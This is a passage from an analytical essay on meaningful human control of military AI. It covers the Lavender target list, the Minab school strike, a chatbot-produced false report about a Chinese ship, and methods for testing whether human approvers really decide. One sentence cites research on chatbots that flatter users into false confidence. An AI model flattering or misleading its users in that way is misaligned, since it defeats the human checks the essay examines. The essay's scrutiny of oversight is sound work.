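The result is different for the senior commanders. Abraham's sources said that the length of the list depended on the army's threshold for counting someone as an operative, and that the army accepted 15 or 20 civilian deaths in a strike on a junior militant. Lowering the threshold or permitting more civilian deaths would have produced more strikes, so the system seems to have responded well to what those commanders wanted. Whoever approved the wide use of the list after the sample check knew the approximate error rate and could see that others would hold them responsible. They resemble the commander in the 2018 paper who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon, whom Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven regard as in control.

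That would put Lavender under meaningful human control at the top of the chain, while the officer with 20 seconds per name only approved its output. But on Veluwenkamp's reading, a system has to respond to the good reasons in the case, and Lavender failed to do so for anyone it wrongly marked if their sex was the only thing that could have saved them. If the sources are right, the officer whose approval the army would cite had the least control on either reading.

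Kozlovski's point about choices that reasons leave open also applies to the rating threshold for targets. The law of war presumes that a person is a civilian when there is doubt, which rules out a very low threshold but doesn't set an exact one. Careful people could disagree about whether to require 90 or 95, because the higher threshold spares more people who are not militants but also misses more militants. Somebody in the army made that choice for thousands of people at once, and the approving officer could affect it only by refusing names he had no time to investigate.

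If the Israeli military's account is right, the verdict could change completely. An analyst who has time to open the underlying intelligence, does so, and rejects nominations it doesn't support is making a decision about each person. The army's records would show which account is closer to the truth: how long each review took, what evidence the analyst opened, how often and why analysts rejected names, and when the threshold changed. An inspector would also have to compare the rejections with what later turned out to be mistakes, because the rejection rate alone would not settle the matter.

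### Maven and the school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war with Iran, missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab, killing more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. The Trump administration first tried to blame Iran, but weapons analysts identified the fragments as parts of an American Tomahawk. Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* reports that the United States has not disputed responsibility since.

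American forces were using two kinds of AI in the Iran war. The Maven Smart System, a Palantir product that NATO had also bought, combines more than 150 data inputs. Claude is a language model made by Anthropic. *Anthropic's Claude AI being used in Iran war by U.S. military* cites two sources who told CBS News that the military used Claude in the attack on Iran, although the government had just banned it after a dispute over mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon has not said exactly how it used the model. In *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*, Lyngaas cites several sources who said that tools such as Claude sifted data and flagged potential targets for commanders. In *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push*, Livingstone (2026) relays a Washington Post report that the software generated hundreds of strike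 coordinates in the first 24 hours, helping American forces hit more than 1,000 targets.

The Pentagon began an investigation in March and has not published its findings. In October, advisers to the defence secretary planned to hold the report back until at least after the November elections, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. Officials said the inquiry had been nearly complete for months, while a Pentagon spokesperson called it ongoing.

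Most of what is publicly known about its findings comes from Bloomberg, which spoke to more than two dozen current and former officials. The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike* summarises their account. The school stood on land that had once belonged to a military compound, and the main targeting database still listed the site as an Iranian Revolutionary Guard facility. By about 2017 walls separated the school from the compound, and commercial satellite images from 2018 showed a football field and children's markings. Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike* explains that an analyst recorded changes to the site in 2019, but in a system that wasn't connected to the targeting database. Staff reviewed the building again in later years and still didn't update the main entry.

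Officials also told Bloomberg that some personnel at US Central Command, which conducted the strike, relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir answered that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that nothing showed its software to be at fault. The evidence on the main questions is uneven:

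| Question | Evidence so far | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| Did American missiles hit the school? | Missile fragments, and no continued American denial | Established |
| Did planners use outdated intelligence? | Several groups of anonymous officials say so | Widely reported, but in no published Pentagon finding |
| Did staff rely too much on Maven? | Officials familiar with the inquiry say some did | Reported, though Palantir denies that its software was at fault |
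| Did Maven or Claude nominate the school? | No public evidence about this particular target | Not established |
| Did someone check whether the building was still military? | Members of Congress asked in March | No published answer |

Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* reports that a UN-backed fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks. The finding was not about the software. The White House dismissed the UN Human Rights Council, to which the mission reports, as having achieved nothing for human rights.

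Other sources blame people, including Albergotti's (2026) *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, which cites former military officials and people familiar with the bombing campaign. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led Project Maven, said there is no excuse for a command that fails to verify its intelligence, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. He also said targeting had withered as a career field over two decades while the military concentrated on counterterrorism.

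These accounts are compatible with Bloomberg's. If the database was wrong because nobody had corrected it, human neglect caused the error. But according to Bloomberg, some Central Command staff believed the software was checking for such errors, and they may have left this one alone for that reason. By contrast, the faulty fuel gauge in Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's example works because the crew knows about the fault and corrects for it.

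The tracking condition is met if the target would have come off the list because the building was a school. The analyst's note had no chance of reaching the planners automatically, because the two systems were not connected, and better software at a later step would not have changed that. The error could still have been caught in other ways. Recent satellite pictures could have shown the playground, or a reviewer could have corrected the entry. A civilian harm team could have asked who used the building, but the Pentagon had cut those teams, and officials said that no team member reviewed the site. The failure of all these routes for the same building suggests that the system responded poorly to changes in how people used a site. One strike is not enough to measure how poorly. Estimating s would require counting other sites whose use had changed and how many of them the staff removed in time.

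The New York Times reported that targeting officials used satellite pictures about seven years old that didn't show the school. This is hard to reconcile with the site's history, because pictures of that age would date from around 2019, after the walls and the football field had appeared. The officials may have used an older or less detailed picture, or failed to recognise what they saw. The difference matters because the first problem calls for better data, while carrying on after seeing a football field calls for better review.

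If the reported facts are right, tracing fails because of a split like the one between the programmers and the commanders in the 2018 example. Palantir knew, or at least now says, that finding deficiencies in the intelligence was not its job. Staff at Central Command had the duty to verify targets, and some of them thought the software was helping them do so. People familiar with Palantir's contracts told Bloomberg that the government is responsible for the quality of the data, but that users' expectations can come to differ from a contract's terms.

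A defender of the staff would say that the expectation was natural, since the software combined so many sources that people could easily assume it compared them. A critic would answer that anyone at Central Command could have checked by entering a site with contradictory records and watching what happened. On van den Hoven's view of the duty to check, someone must answer for not doing this before a war, and the responsibility may lie with whoever trained the staff and approved the system.

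Responsibility may also lie further up the chain of command. Officials said the order for an overwhelming opening assault left less time to finalise targets. Whoever gave that order, and whoever had already cut the teams that look for civilians, could have foreseen that with fewer people and less time to check targets, the force would hit some sites that were no longer military. They could not have foreseen that it would hit this school on this day, but the risk they could foresee was specific enough to give them a reason to act differently.

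An investigator would need this target's history to judge the software's role. The history would show whether the site was already on a list before the war or whether software added it or moved it up. It would also show which pictures were in the file, when they were taken, who opened them, and what those people had been taught about Maven. Palantir has since added tools that recheck the underlying intelligence, and a person familiar with the work says the tools have already found anomalies. If they can find outdated sites, running the February list through them would show how many others the staff missed.

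### The report about a Chinese ship

In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report about a Chinese ship in the Middle East circulated in the US military. The report stated that the ship was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme, and the military began planning to intercept it. CNN disclosed the episode on 18 September in Lillis and Cohen's *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (2026).

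Israel National News' *AI-generated false report nearly triggered US military action against Chinese ship* (2026) reports that an analyst at US Special Operations Command asked a chatbot to assess intelligence about the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the result into a standard intelligence report and sent it out. Four sources told CNN that the military moved to intercept the ship. Two said armed personnel were preparing to board, and two said aircraft were already in the air. Shortly before the operation was due to begin, officials examined the intelligence more closely, discovered how the analyst had produced it, and called the operation off.

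All of this rests on CNN's anonymous sources. Many other outlets carried the story, but they repeated CNN without independently confirming it. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) says the Pentagon did not respond to CNN and Central Command gave no immediate answer. One source called the report "entirely false", but CNN couldn't establish what the ship was carrying or whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product.

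Suppose the admiral who had to approve the boarding was careful. The admiral reads the whole report twice and considers shadowing the ship or approaching Beijing instead. After two hours, having weighed the danger of a new nuclear programme against the danger of a fight with China, the admiral orders the boarding. This is the admiral's own decision about how much risk to accept. But like the commander who deliberates for two hours over an old map, the admiral would have reached the same decision if the hold had contained harmless goods, because the report would have described the same cargo.

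More readers would not have helped if they all had only the report. Five officers who each had a 90% chance of noticing an error visible in the report would almost certainly catch it between them, but none of them could notice an error that the report gave no sign of. To find such an error, someone has to check the manifest or how the analyst reached the conclusion.

The format of the report made that less likely. Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* describes it as a kind of document that military decision-makers usually treat as reliable. This habit was reasonable when trained analysts had to do the work to produce such a document, because the layout was then a sign that someone had weighed the sources. A chatbot can produce the same layout without that work. Officers who trust the layout make the same kind of mistake as the planning tool that spared bridges with awnings,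 because they respond to a feature that used to accompany the analysts' work.

A person stopped the operation, but whether this shows that human control worked depends on why officials looked again. If a rule requires someone to trace the original evidence before any boarding of a foreign ship, the same check would have caught many similar reports, and the system was responding to the facts, though late. If officials looked again only because one officer happened to be curious, a different officer on duty would have let the boarding go ahead. CNN's account doesn't settle this. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI 'almost started a war' between US and China*, intelligence experts say the government has no single standard for verifying what such tools produce, and one of CNN's sources said that similar errors had occurred before. Both points make luck a more plausible explanation but don't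 prove it.

The tracing condition also looks weak here. The analyst knew that a chatbot had done the work but apparently not how badly it could go wrong. The officers preparing the boarding would have expected to answer for it, but they didn't know that a chatbot was involved, so they had no reason to ask about its limits. To settle the case, an investigator would need the analyst's exchanges with the chatbot, the original manifest, any review before the report went out, and a record of what prompted the second look.

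### Fast approval and wrong advice

The military case for these tools starts with the danger of delay. If a missile crew can fire and hide within ten minutes, a staff that needs half an hour to approve a strike will always act too late, and the next missile may kill people whom a faster staff would have saved. Ynet attributes the push for quicker decisions partly to concern that the United States could fall behind China. Defenders of the tools add that people still make the final decision. Particle.news' *Pentagon Probes AI Role After U.S. Strike On Iranian School* reports that Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads Central Command, said his forces used "a variety of advanced AI tools" to help pick targets and insisted that humans had approved the strike on Minab.

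This is a good argument if officers use the time that software saves to look more closely at the cases that need judgement. In the war with Iran, they seem to have used it mostly to strike more targets. People familiar with the Pentagon's review said that Maven helped cut much of the staff work on target lists from hours to minutes. American forces then struck more than 1,000 targets in a day. Ten officers working round the clock would have had about 14 minutes for each target, while one officer spending 20 seconds on each could have approved them all in under six hours. The number of reviewers isn't public, and staffs had prepared some targets long before the war, so the pace alone doesn't prove that anyone hurried. Another of CNN's sources, who knows current military policy, said there was "no real guidance" on how a human in the loop would prevent civilian casualties.

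The argument also assumes that a person who sees a machine's answer can still judge it independently. Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave of the Wharton School tested this in a 2026 working paper, *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*. In three experiments, 1,372 people solved puzzles adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which the tempting answer is wrong. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball together cost $1.10, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The ball costs five cents, but many people say ten. Participants could consult a chatbot, and hidden instructions determined whether it gave a right or a wrong answer.

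In the first experiment, people were about 25 percentage points more accurate with a correct chatbot than with no chatbot, and about 15 points less accurate with a wrong one. The chatbot also made people more confident, even when it had misled them. The second experiment added a time limit. A correct chatbot offset some of the accuracy people lost by hurrying, but a wrong one lowered their accuracy with or without the limit. In the third, payment for correct answers and immediate feedback improved performance but didn't remove the chatbot's effect.

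Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender". The rise in confidence suggests that many people didn't notice the AI's mistakes, although Defense One (2026) describes them as relying on its judgement even when they know it is wrong. Not noticing would be worse for an approval step, because an officer who hasn't noticed a mistake has no reason to refuse. Defense One also cites a Princeton paper on chatbots that flatter their users and leave them with a false sense of confidence. Such a chatbot could give an analyst who already suspects a ship the answer they expect, though nobody has reported this in the Chinese case.

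The sizes of the two effects also show why average results can mislead. If the effects stayed the same however often the chatbot erred, any chatbot right more than 37.5% of the time would raise the average score, and one right 95% of the time would raise it by about 23 points. An army could truthfully report that its officers choose better with the software than without it, even though they catch fewer errors when the software is wrong, which is the situation human approval is meant to guard against.

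These figures don't transfer directly to trained officers. The participants weren't approving strikes, and no one would die if they were careless. Officers have professional knowledge, legal duties and, in a good headquarters, colleagues who disagree with them. An army can also train them to expect mistakes. In some ways, though, their task is harder. Participants could find the price of the ball by doing the sum, but an officer can't discover that a target file is out of date just by thinking about it. Participants also met wrong answers fairly often, whereas an officer who has seen two hundred good nominations in a row will probably be less alert to the next one. The direction of the effect may well be the same for officers, but the 15 points aren't a sound estimate of how often they would approve a wrong target.

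### What a record of approval leaves out

The members of Congress who wrote about Minab asked whether a human had verified the accuracy of the target. The Pentagon could truthfully answer yes if an officer had compared the coordinates with the database entry and confirmed that they matched. The missiles would then have hit the building the database described. Testing for tracking means asking whether the officer's check would have come out differently because the building was a school. If the officer had only the old entry to look at, it would not have, however conscientious the officer was.

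Under a rule that only requires human approval, every bad approval counts as the approver's lapse, and the usual remedy is to give that person more time or training. More time might have changed the result in Gaza, if officers had other intelligence to consult and permission to reject the machine's proposals. At Minab and in the case of the ship, an approver would have learned nothing new from more time with the file. Those problems have to be fixed by whoever keeps the database, or whoever lets a chatbot's conclusion circulate without marking its origin. Under the tracing condition, blaming the approver may be unfair as well as useless. Central Command's staff could have tested Maven before the war, but an officer who received the report on the ship had no sign that there was anything to test.

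All three verdicts are provisional. The Lavender case lacks evidence on how often analysts rejected a name and why. Nobody outside the Minab inquiry can say whether software nominated the school, ranked it or only displayed an entry that people had already approved. The verdict on the ship depends on what led someone to look again.

Armed forces have legitimate reasons to keep some of this secret, but under the 2018 account the army still bears the burden of proof. It could open its records to an inspector with the right clearance and publish only the conclusion. An army that says a human approved each strike hasn't shown that the strikes were under meaningful human control until someone outside the chain of command has seen such records.

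## Turning the conditions into checks, and the tests made so far

An inspector with access to an army's records still has to know what to look for, because logs have no entry for responsiveness to moral reasons. Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, tried to make tracking and tracing more concrete by proposing four properties that engineers could design for. Their examples are automated cars and software that scores job applicants from video interviews, but the properties also apply to a military headquarters.

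### Four properties and what an inspector could look for

**Moral operational design domain.** Carmakers use "operational design domain" for the conditions in which a car's automation can work, such as certain roads and weather. The moral version adds limits on what the system ought to do. A hammer can injure someone, for example, but people ought to use it for nails. *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* (van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues, 2023) describes a similar limit on Goalkeeper, a naval gun that can fire at incoming missiles by itself. Navies use this mode only in open water, where falling debris does less harm and targets are easy to identify.

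The people and the machine need **compatible representations** of the task and of each other's abilities. Without them, a driver might think the car is steering when its software has left the steering to the driver, so neither is steering.

**Responsibility should match ability and authority.** Nobody should have more authority than they are able to use, or more responsibility than authority. A driver warned one second before a crash has the authority to steer but not the ability to avoid the crash.

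**Explicit links to responsible humans.** A forward link means that people who make a morally significant choice about the system know at the time that they are responsible for it. A backward link means that an investigator can work back from something the system did to the human choices that led to it. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues acknowledge that these links may demand more than the original tracing condition, because people have to log their choices.

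| Property | What an inspector of a headquarters could look for | Could it expose ratification? |
|---|---|---|
| Moral operational design domain | A written list of where and for what the army permits the software, and a sample of plans to compare with it | Rarely, since a commander can sign permitted plans unread |
| Compatible representations | Whether the commander and the staff, asked separately, describe the software's data and limits correctly | Sometimes, since a commander who can't say what a plan risks has probably not weighed the risk |
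| Responsibility matched to ability and authority | How many plans an officer signs per hour, what the officer can open, and what happens after a refusal | Yes, if the officer had no real chance to decide |
| Explicit links to responsible humans | A path from one shell back to the people who set the limits, the weights and the target, with their reasons | Yes, if the path ends at a default setting or a signature without reasons |

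An officer who has to sign 90 plans an hour has 40 seconds for each, which an inspector can work out from a duty roster. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues describe a civilian equivalent, a manager who has final authority over hiring but just signs off on the software's recommendations. They treat this as a lack of ability. That seems right for a manager who has lost the skill to judge applicants, but an officer with plenty of time and skill may still not read the plans. An inspector who checks whether officers' ability matches their responsibility can therefore show that an officer could not have made a decision, but not that the officer did make one.

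A log has a similar weakness, because it doesn't show whether an officer thought carefully before signing. An army could ask officers to record why they preferred a plan to the next best one. The answer "It ranked first" would be good evidence that the officer had only ratified the ranking. But if officers had to write a reason for every order, they would probably soon rely on a few stock phrases.

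Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues arrived at the four properties by brainstorming solutions and grouping them, so they have no proof that the four cover everything the conditions require. They call the properties necessary but not sufficient, and say a system can have each to a greater or lesser degree. How much is enough depends on the case, so an inspector can't add up the results and compare them with a pass mark.

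### Measuring the conditions in cars

Much of the measurement work has been in automated driving. Calvert (2025), in *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, reports that progress in defence has stalled, while companies developing automated vehicles want more practical descriptions. One method in the review, from a paper Calvert co-wrote, scores tracing by using a "cascade model" to rate how far each person involved with an automated car can exert meaningful control. A high score would show that suitable people are involved, but not that the car responds to their reasons.

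Other work quantifies tracking. *A Framework for Human-Reason-Aligned Trajectory Evaluation in Automated Vehicles* (2025) is about judging a car's possible paths by how well they fit human reasons. Suryana, Bierenga and colleagues (2026) write in *CARE-Drive* that methods that select paths this way need access to the intermediate steps of a car's software, which a single large model doesn't provide. The CARE-Drive test needs only the model's inputs and outputs.

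In the test, a car is stuck behind a cyclist on a road where double solid lines forbid overtaking. A model that takes images and text has to choose between overtaking and staying behind. The researchers gave it the scene either with only a description of its task or with 13 human reasons added, including safety, rule compliance, comfort and fairness. They also varied how soon an oncoming vehicle would arrive, whether another car was behind and how long the wait had lasted. Because a model can answer the same question differently each time, they ran each condition 30 times.

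The added reasons moved the model's choices towards what experts had recommended, which in the basic scene was usually to overtake despite the lines. But the model responded to some changes in the scene more than others. Some of the agreement with the experts comes from the design, since the researchers had first picked the model and prompt style that matched the experts most often. They also added all 13 reasons together every time, so the test can't show which ones mattered.

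Suryana, Nordhoff and colleagues (2024), in *User Perception of Partially Automated Driving Systems*, compared tracking with how drivers feel. They used interviews from Nordhoff and De Winter's *Why do drivers and automation disengage the automation?* (2023) with 103 users of Tesla's "Full Self-Driving" Beta, software that drives while a human supervises, and kept 99 of them. A program searched the transcripts for driving tasks mentioned close to words such as "safe" or "trust". The researchers then judged from each passage whether the car had done what the driver wanted. Adding up their counts for accelerating, braking, changing lanes and keeping in lane gives these totals:

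| What the driver felt | The car did what the driver wanted | The car did not |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 41 | 13 |
| Unsafe | 0 | 37 |
| Trust | 22 | 2 |
| Lack of trust | 1 | 9 |

In 13 of the 50 passages about safety where the car had not done what the driver wanted, the driver felt safe anyway. One driver kept a foot on the accelerator, ready to override sudden braking, and felt very safe as a result. Others thought the car drove better than they did. A commander might likewise feel in control of planning software because refusing a plan is easy and the software is usually right.

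The zero in the table is weaker evidence than it looks. The researchers had only the drivers' accounts, and a driver who calls a manoeuvre unsafe implies that the car did something unwanted. The drivers also came from Tesla forums and social media, so they may have been unusually keen on the software.

In *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, George, Suryana and colleagues (2026) measured behaviour as well as feelings. They put 24 drivers in a simulator where the car kept its own speed and shared the steering with them. In every automated trial, the car failed to detect a motorcyclist, gave no warning, and steered towards a collision that the driver had to prevent. In one mode, the driver and the software could turn the wheel at the same time, while in the other, the software gave way as soon as the driver applied enough force. After each trial, drivers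 rated statements based on three of the four properties, such as whether the car had understood their intentions.

Drivers reacted faster when they shared the wheel continuously with the software. As the researchers had predicted, the harder a driver and the software pulled against each other, the less the driver felt understood. People who reacted slowly felt more in control, though the researchers had expected the opposite. Perhaps a driver who feels at ease waits longer before stepping in, but the study can't establish whether that is the reason. George and colleagues present their results as preliminary evidence for the method, because the sample was small and drawn from the students and researchers around one university. Still, together with the Tesla interviews, the study gives a reason not to accept a commander's feeling of control as proof of control.

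Driving is much easier to score than a military plan. In the cyclist case, the model had two options, a clear traffic rule and a reference answer from experts. In the simulator, nobody disputed that the car should avoid the motorcyclist, and the researchers could time the driver's response. A staff could keep its fire away from a village by moving the guns, changing the hour or crossing somewhere else, and an inspector would have to recognise all three as responses to the same fact. Plans often have no reference answer either, because good officers would rank them differently.

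Ambiguity is also common on ordinary roads, which is why *Principles and Reasons Behind Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (2025) proposes tracking as a basis for guidelines on car behaviour. But cars overtake cyclists every day, so researchers can collect many similar cases. This is harder for command decisions, because a brigade may cross a particular river only once, against an enemy who changes position in response.

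### A definition that bars machines from moral decisions

Van Diggelen and colleagues at the Dutch research organisation TNO define meaningful human control more strictly. They require humans to make every moral decision, meaning any decision that affects human values such as safety or privacy, and to have enough time and information to do so. Under their definition, a machine may carry out a moral decision that people made earlier, as a guided torpedo does, but it may not autonomously do anything that influences the decision's outcome.

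Taken literally, this rules out any useful decision support. Armies buy planning software to influence what commanders choose, and even a tool that only counts the people in a village affects the decision to fire. Yet van Diggelen and colleagues also allow a machine to perform moral tasks, such as analyzing courses of action and assessing collateral damage, in close collaboration with a human.

A narrower reading, under which a machine may influence the outcome by applying standards that people have set but may not set the standards itself, would remove most of the conflict. Software that ranks plans by weights the commander chose for this operation would pass because, like the torpedo, it carries out a decision. Software with hidden default weights would fail, and a language model told to "avoid unnecessary harm" probably would too, since it has to decide for itself how much harm is necessary.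 Van Diggelen and colleagues admit that the boundary is unclear and that experts have to judge how much freedom a machine has in interpreting its orders.

On this reading, the stricter definition would be more reliable than tracking and tracing for identifying a commander who signs plans without reading them, at least if the plans contain moral choices that nobody else has made. But it could also require more approvals. Van Diggelen and colleagues had eight soldiers carry out a virtual search-and-rescue mission with robot dogs. Several said that human control mattered, but not if it meant a heavier workload, such as approving many of the robot's activities. A soldier who has to approve too many activities will probably stop checking them. The researchers therefore suggest making more of the moral decisions while preparing a mission, when people have time to think.

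### Whom people blame

*In the loop, out of sync*, presented in 2026, reports two online experiments on how laypeople assign blame, with 780 participants in total. All participants read about a hospital where an AI system wrongly gave an incoming patient low priority, and the patient died. They then rated the responsibility of the AI system, the nurse who operated it, the IT staff who designed it and the hospital board that commissioned it.

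In the first experiment, 260 people each read one of three versions, in which the nurse had to authorise the system's decisions (in the loop), could intervene when necessary (on the loop), or had no control once the system was running (out of the loop). Ratings were much the same whether the nurse was in or on the loop, but taking the nurse out of the loop changed the ratings of all three human parties. The change was largest for the nurse, at more than 1.39 standard deviations, and was more than 0.73 for the IT staff and the board. The AI system's rating hardly changed.

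The second experiment, with 520 people, combined the same three versions with a description of a system that either satisfied or violated both tracking and tracing. People blamed the IT staff and the board more when the system violated the conditions, but the violation had no detectable effect on how much they blamed the nurse or the AI system. The effects on the IT staff and the board were statistically clear but fairly small, accounting for about 2% and 3% of the variation in the ratings after allowing for the other factors. Because the experiment varied the two conditions together, it can't show whether people cared about one more than the other.

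The result about the nurse matters most for commanders. If people judge officers as they judged the nurse, an officer who approves a strike can expect about as much blame when the software ignores relevant reasons and nobody understands it as when the system works as it should. This gives some support to Walton's warning that blame falls on the last person to approve, though the participants were judging a hospital nurse rather than an officer in a war.

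These judgements don't show who had control. Tracing depends on whether others could *legitimately* blame someone, and people can blame a nurse unfairly. Van Diggelen and colleagues mention the danger of making a human the scapegoat for faults in a system's design, and a scapegoat could get the same high blame rating as a careless operator. Participants also knew that the patient had died. A commander who signs plans for a year without reading them may have decided nothing, yet attract no blame if there is no accident.

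The ratings can show how people are likely to react to a rule. An army that blamed only the software's designers for a wrongful strike might be right about who had control, but it would have trouble persuading a public that still blames the officer. The ratings also help with the part of tracing that concerns expectations, because they give commanders evidence that others will hold them responsible even if the system was badly designed.

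### Changing one fact and running the plan again

To test directly whether an order would have been different in other circumstances, an inspector could take one approved plan, change a single morally relevant fact or one element of the commander's intent, and run the planning process again. The inspector would then record whether the order changes and at which step, which neither feelings nor blame can show. CARE-Drive does something similar for one model choosing between two actions, but a headquarters would need a version that also tests the people.

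The inspector first has to save the data, the version of the software and the page the commander saw, and write down what result to expect from each change. Otherwise it would be easy to explain away a bad result afterwards. The inspector also needs comparisons in which the order ought to stay the same. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues compare tracking to a thermometer, whose mercury should move with the temperature but not with the humidity. With invented results, a check on the river crossing might look like this:

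| What the inspector changes | Expected result | Result | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | The same order | The same order | The process is stable enough to test |
| The operation's code name | The same order | The same order | This irrelevant detail has no effect |
| The liaison officer reports that 200 people have returned to the village | A different fire plan | The software moves the fire to a ridge, and the commander signs | The software responded, but the commander had nothing to stop |
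| The summary page shows 200 people in the village beside the original fire plan | The commander stops the plan | The commander signs | The commander missed the number or accepted the danger |
| The commander's intent now accepts six hours' delay to spare civilians | A slower plan with less fire near the village | The same order | Nobody turned the new intent into new weights |

The inspector has to insert the reports about the 200 people at two different places. If the inspector changes only the liaison officer's report, good software will correct the plan before it reaches the commander. This is why the record of the northern headquarters, where the machine stopped nearly everything, shows so little about its commander. To test the commander's own review, the inspector also has to put the number directly on the summary page.

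When the commander signs anyway, the inspector has to ask why. A commander who answers "I saw the number, and the guns beside the village were about to sink the boats" made a decision, even if a terrible one, while one who asks "What number?" only ratified the danger to the village. Stopping the plan doesn't prove that the commander made a decision either, because some officers may refuse any plan that mentions civilians. The inspector could run another version in which the number falls to two and the delay would get many soldiers killed. An officer who weighs reasons should at least find that case harder and be able to say why.

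Some changes shouldn't be scored as a pass or a fail. If the intent allows ten more minutes of delay, one good commander might change the plan and another might keep it. The inspector should base the pass mark on facts that ought to stop the order, and use the closer cases only to ask commanders for their reasons.

The check takes a lot of staff time. If ten people need two hours to prepare a plan, running all five rows of the table takes 100 hours. Software is easier to rerun, but if its output varies the inspector needs many runs, because software with a fairly high error rate can still get through a few runs without an error. People are harder to retest because they remember the plan. Another officer can take the commander's place, but if that officer spots the 200 people, the inspector learns only that the page was clear enough for somebody to spot them.

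The result also depends on which facts the inspector thinks to change, and an inspector can miss an unmapped camp as easily as the software can. People who didn't build or buy the software should choose the changes, drawing partly on past accidents. They should keep the changes secret from the contractor, who could otherwise adjust the software to pass the test.

Finally, people behave differently when they know someone is testing them. George and colleagues told their drivers beforehand that the automation might fail and that they would have to intervene, so the drivers were probably more alert than people on an ordinary journey. A commander who expects an inspector to hide a mention of 200 civilians on one page will read every page. An army could mix a few altered plans with hundreds of ordinary ones during a long exercise, without saying which were altered, but officers would still know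 that no real shells would land. Hiding false reports in a real operation would be more realistic but much more dangerous, because it could delay fire that soldiers in the boats needed, or teach officers to dismiss a true report of civilians as another test.
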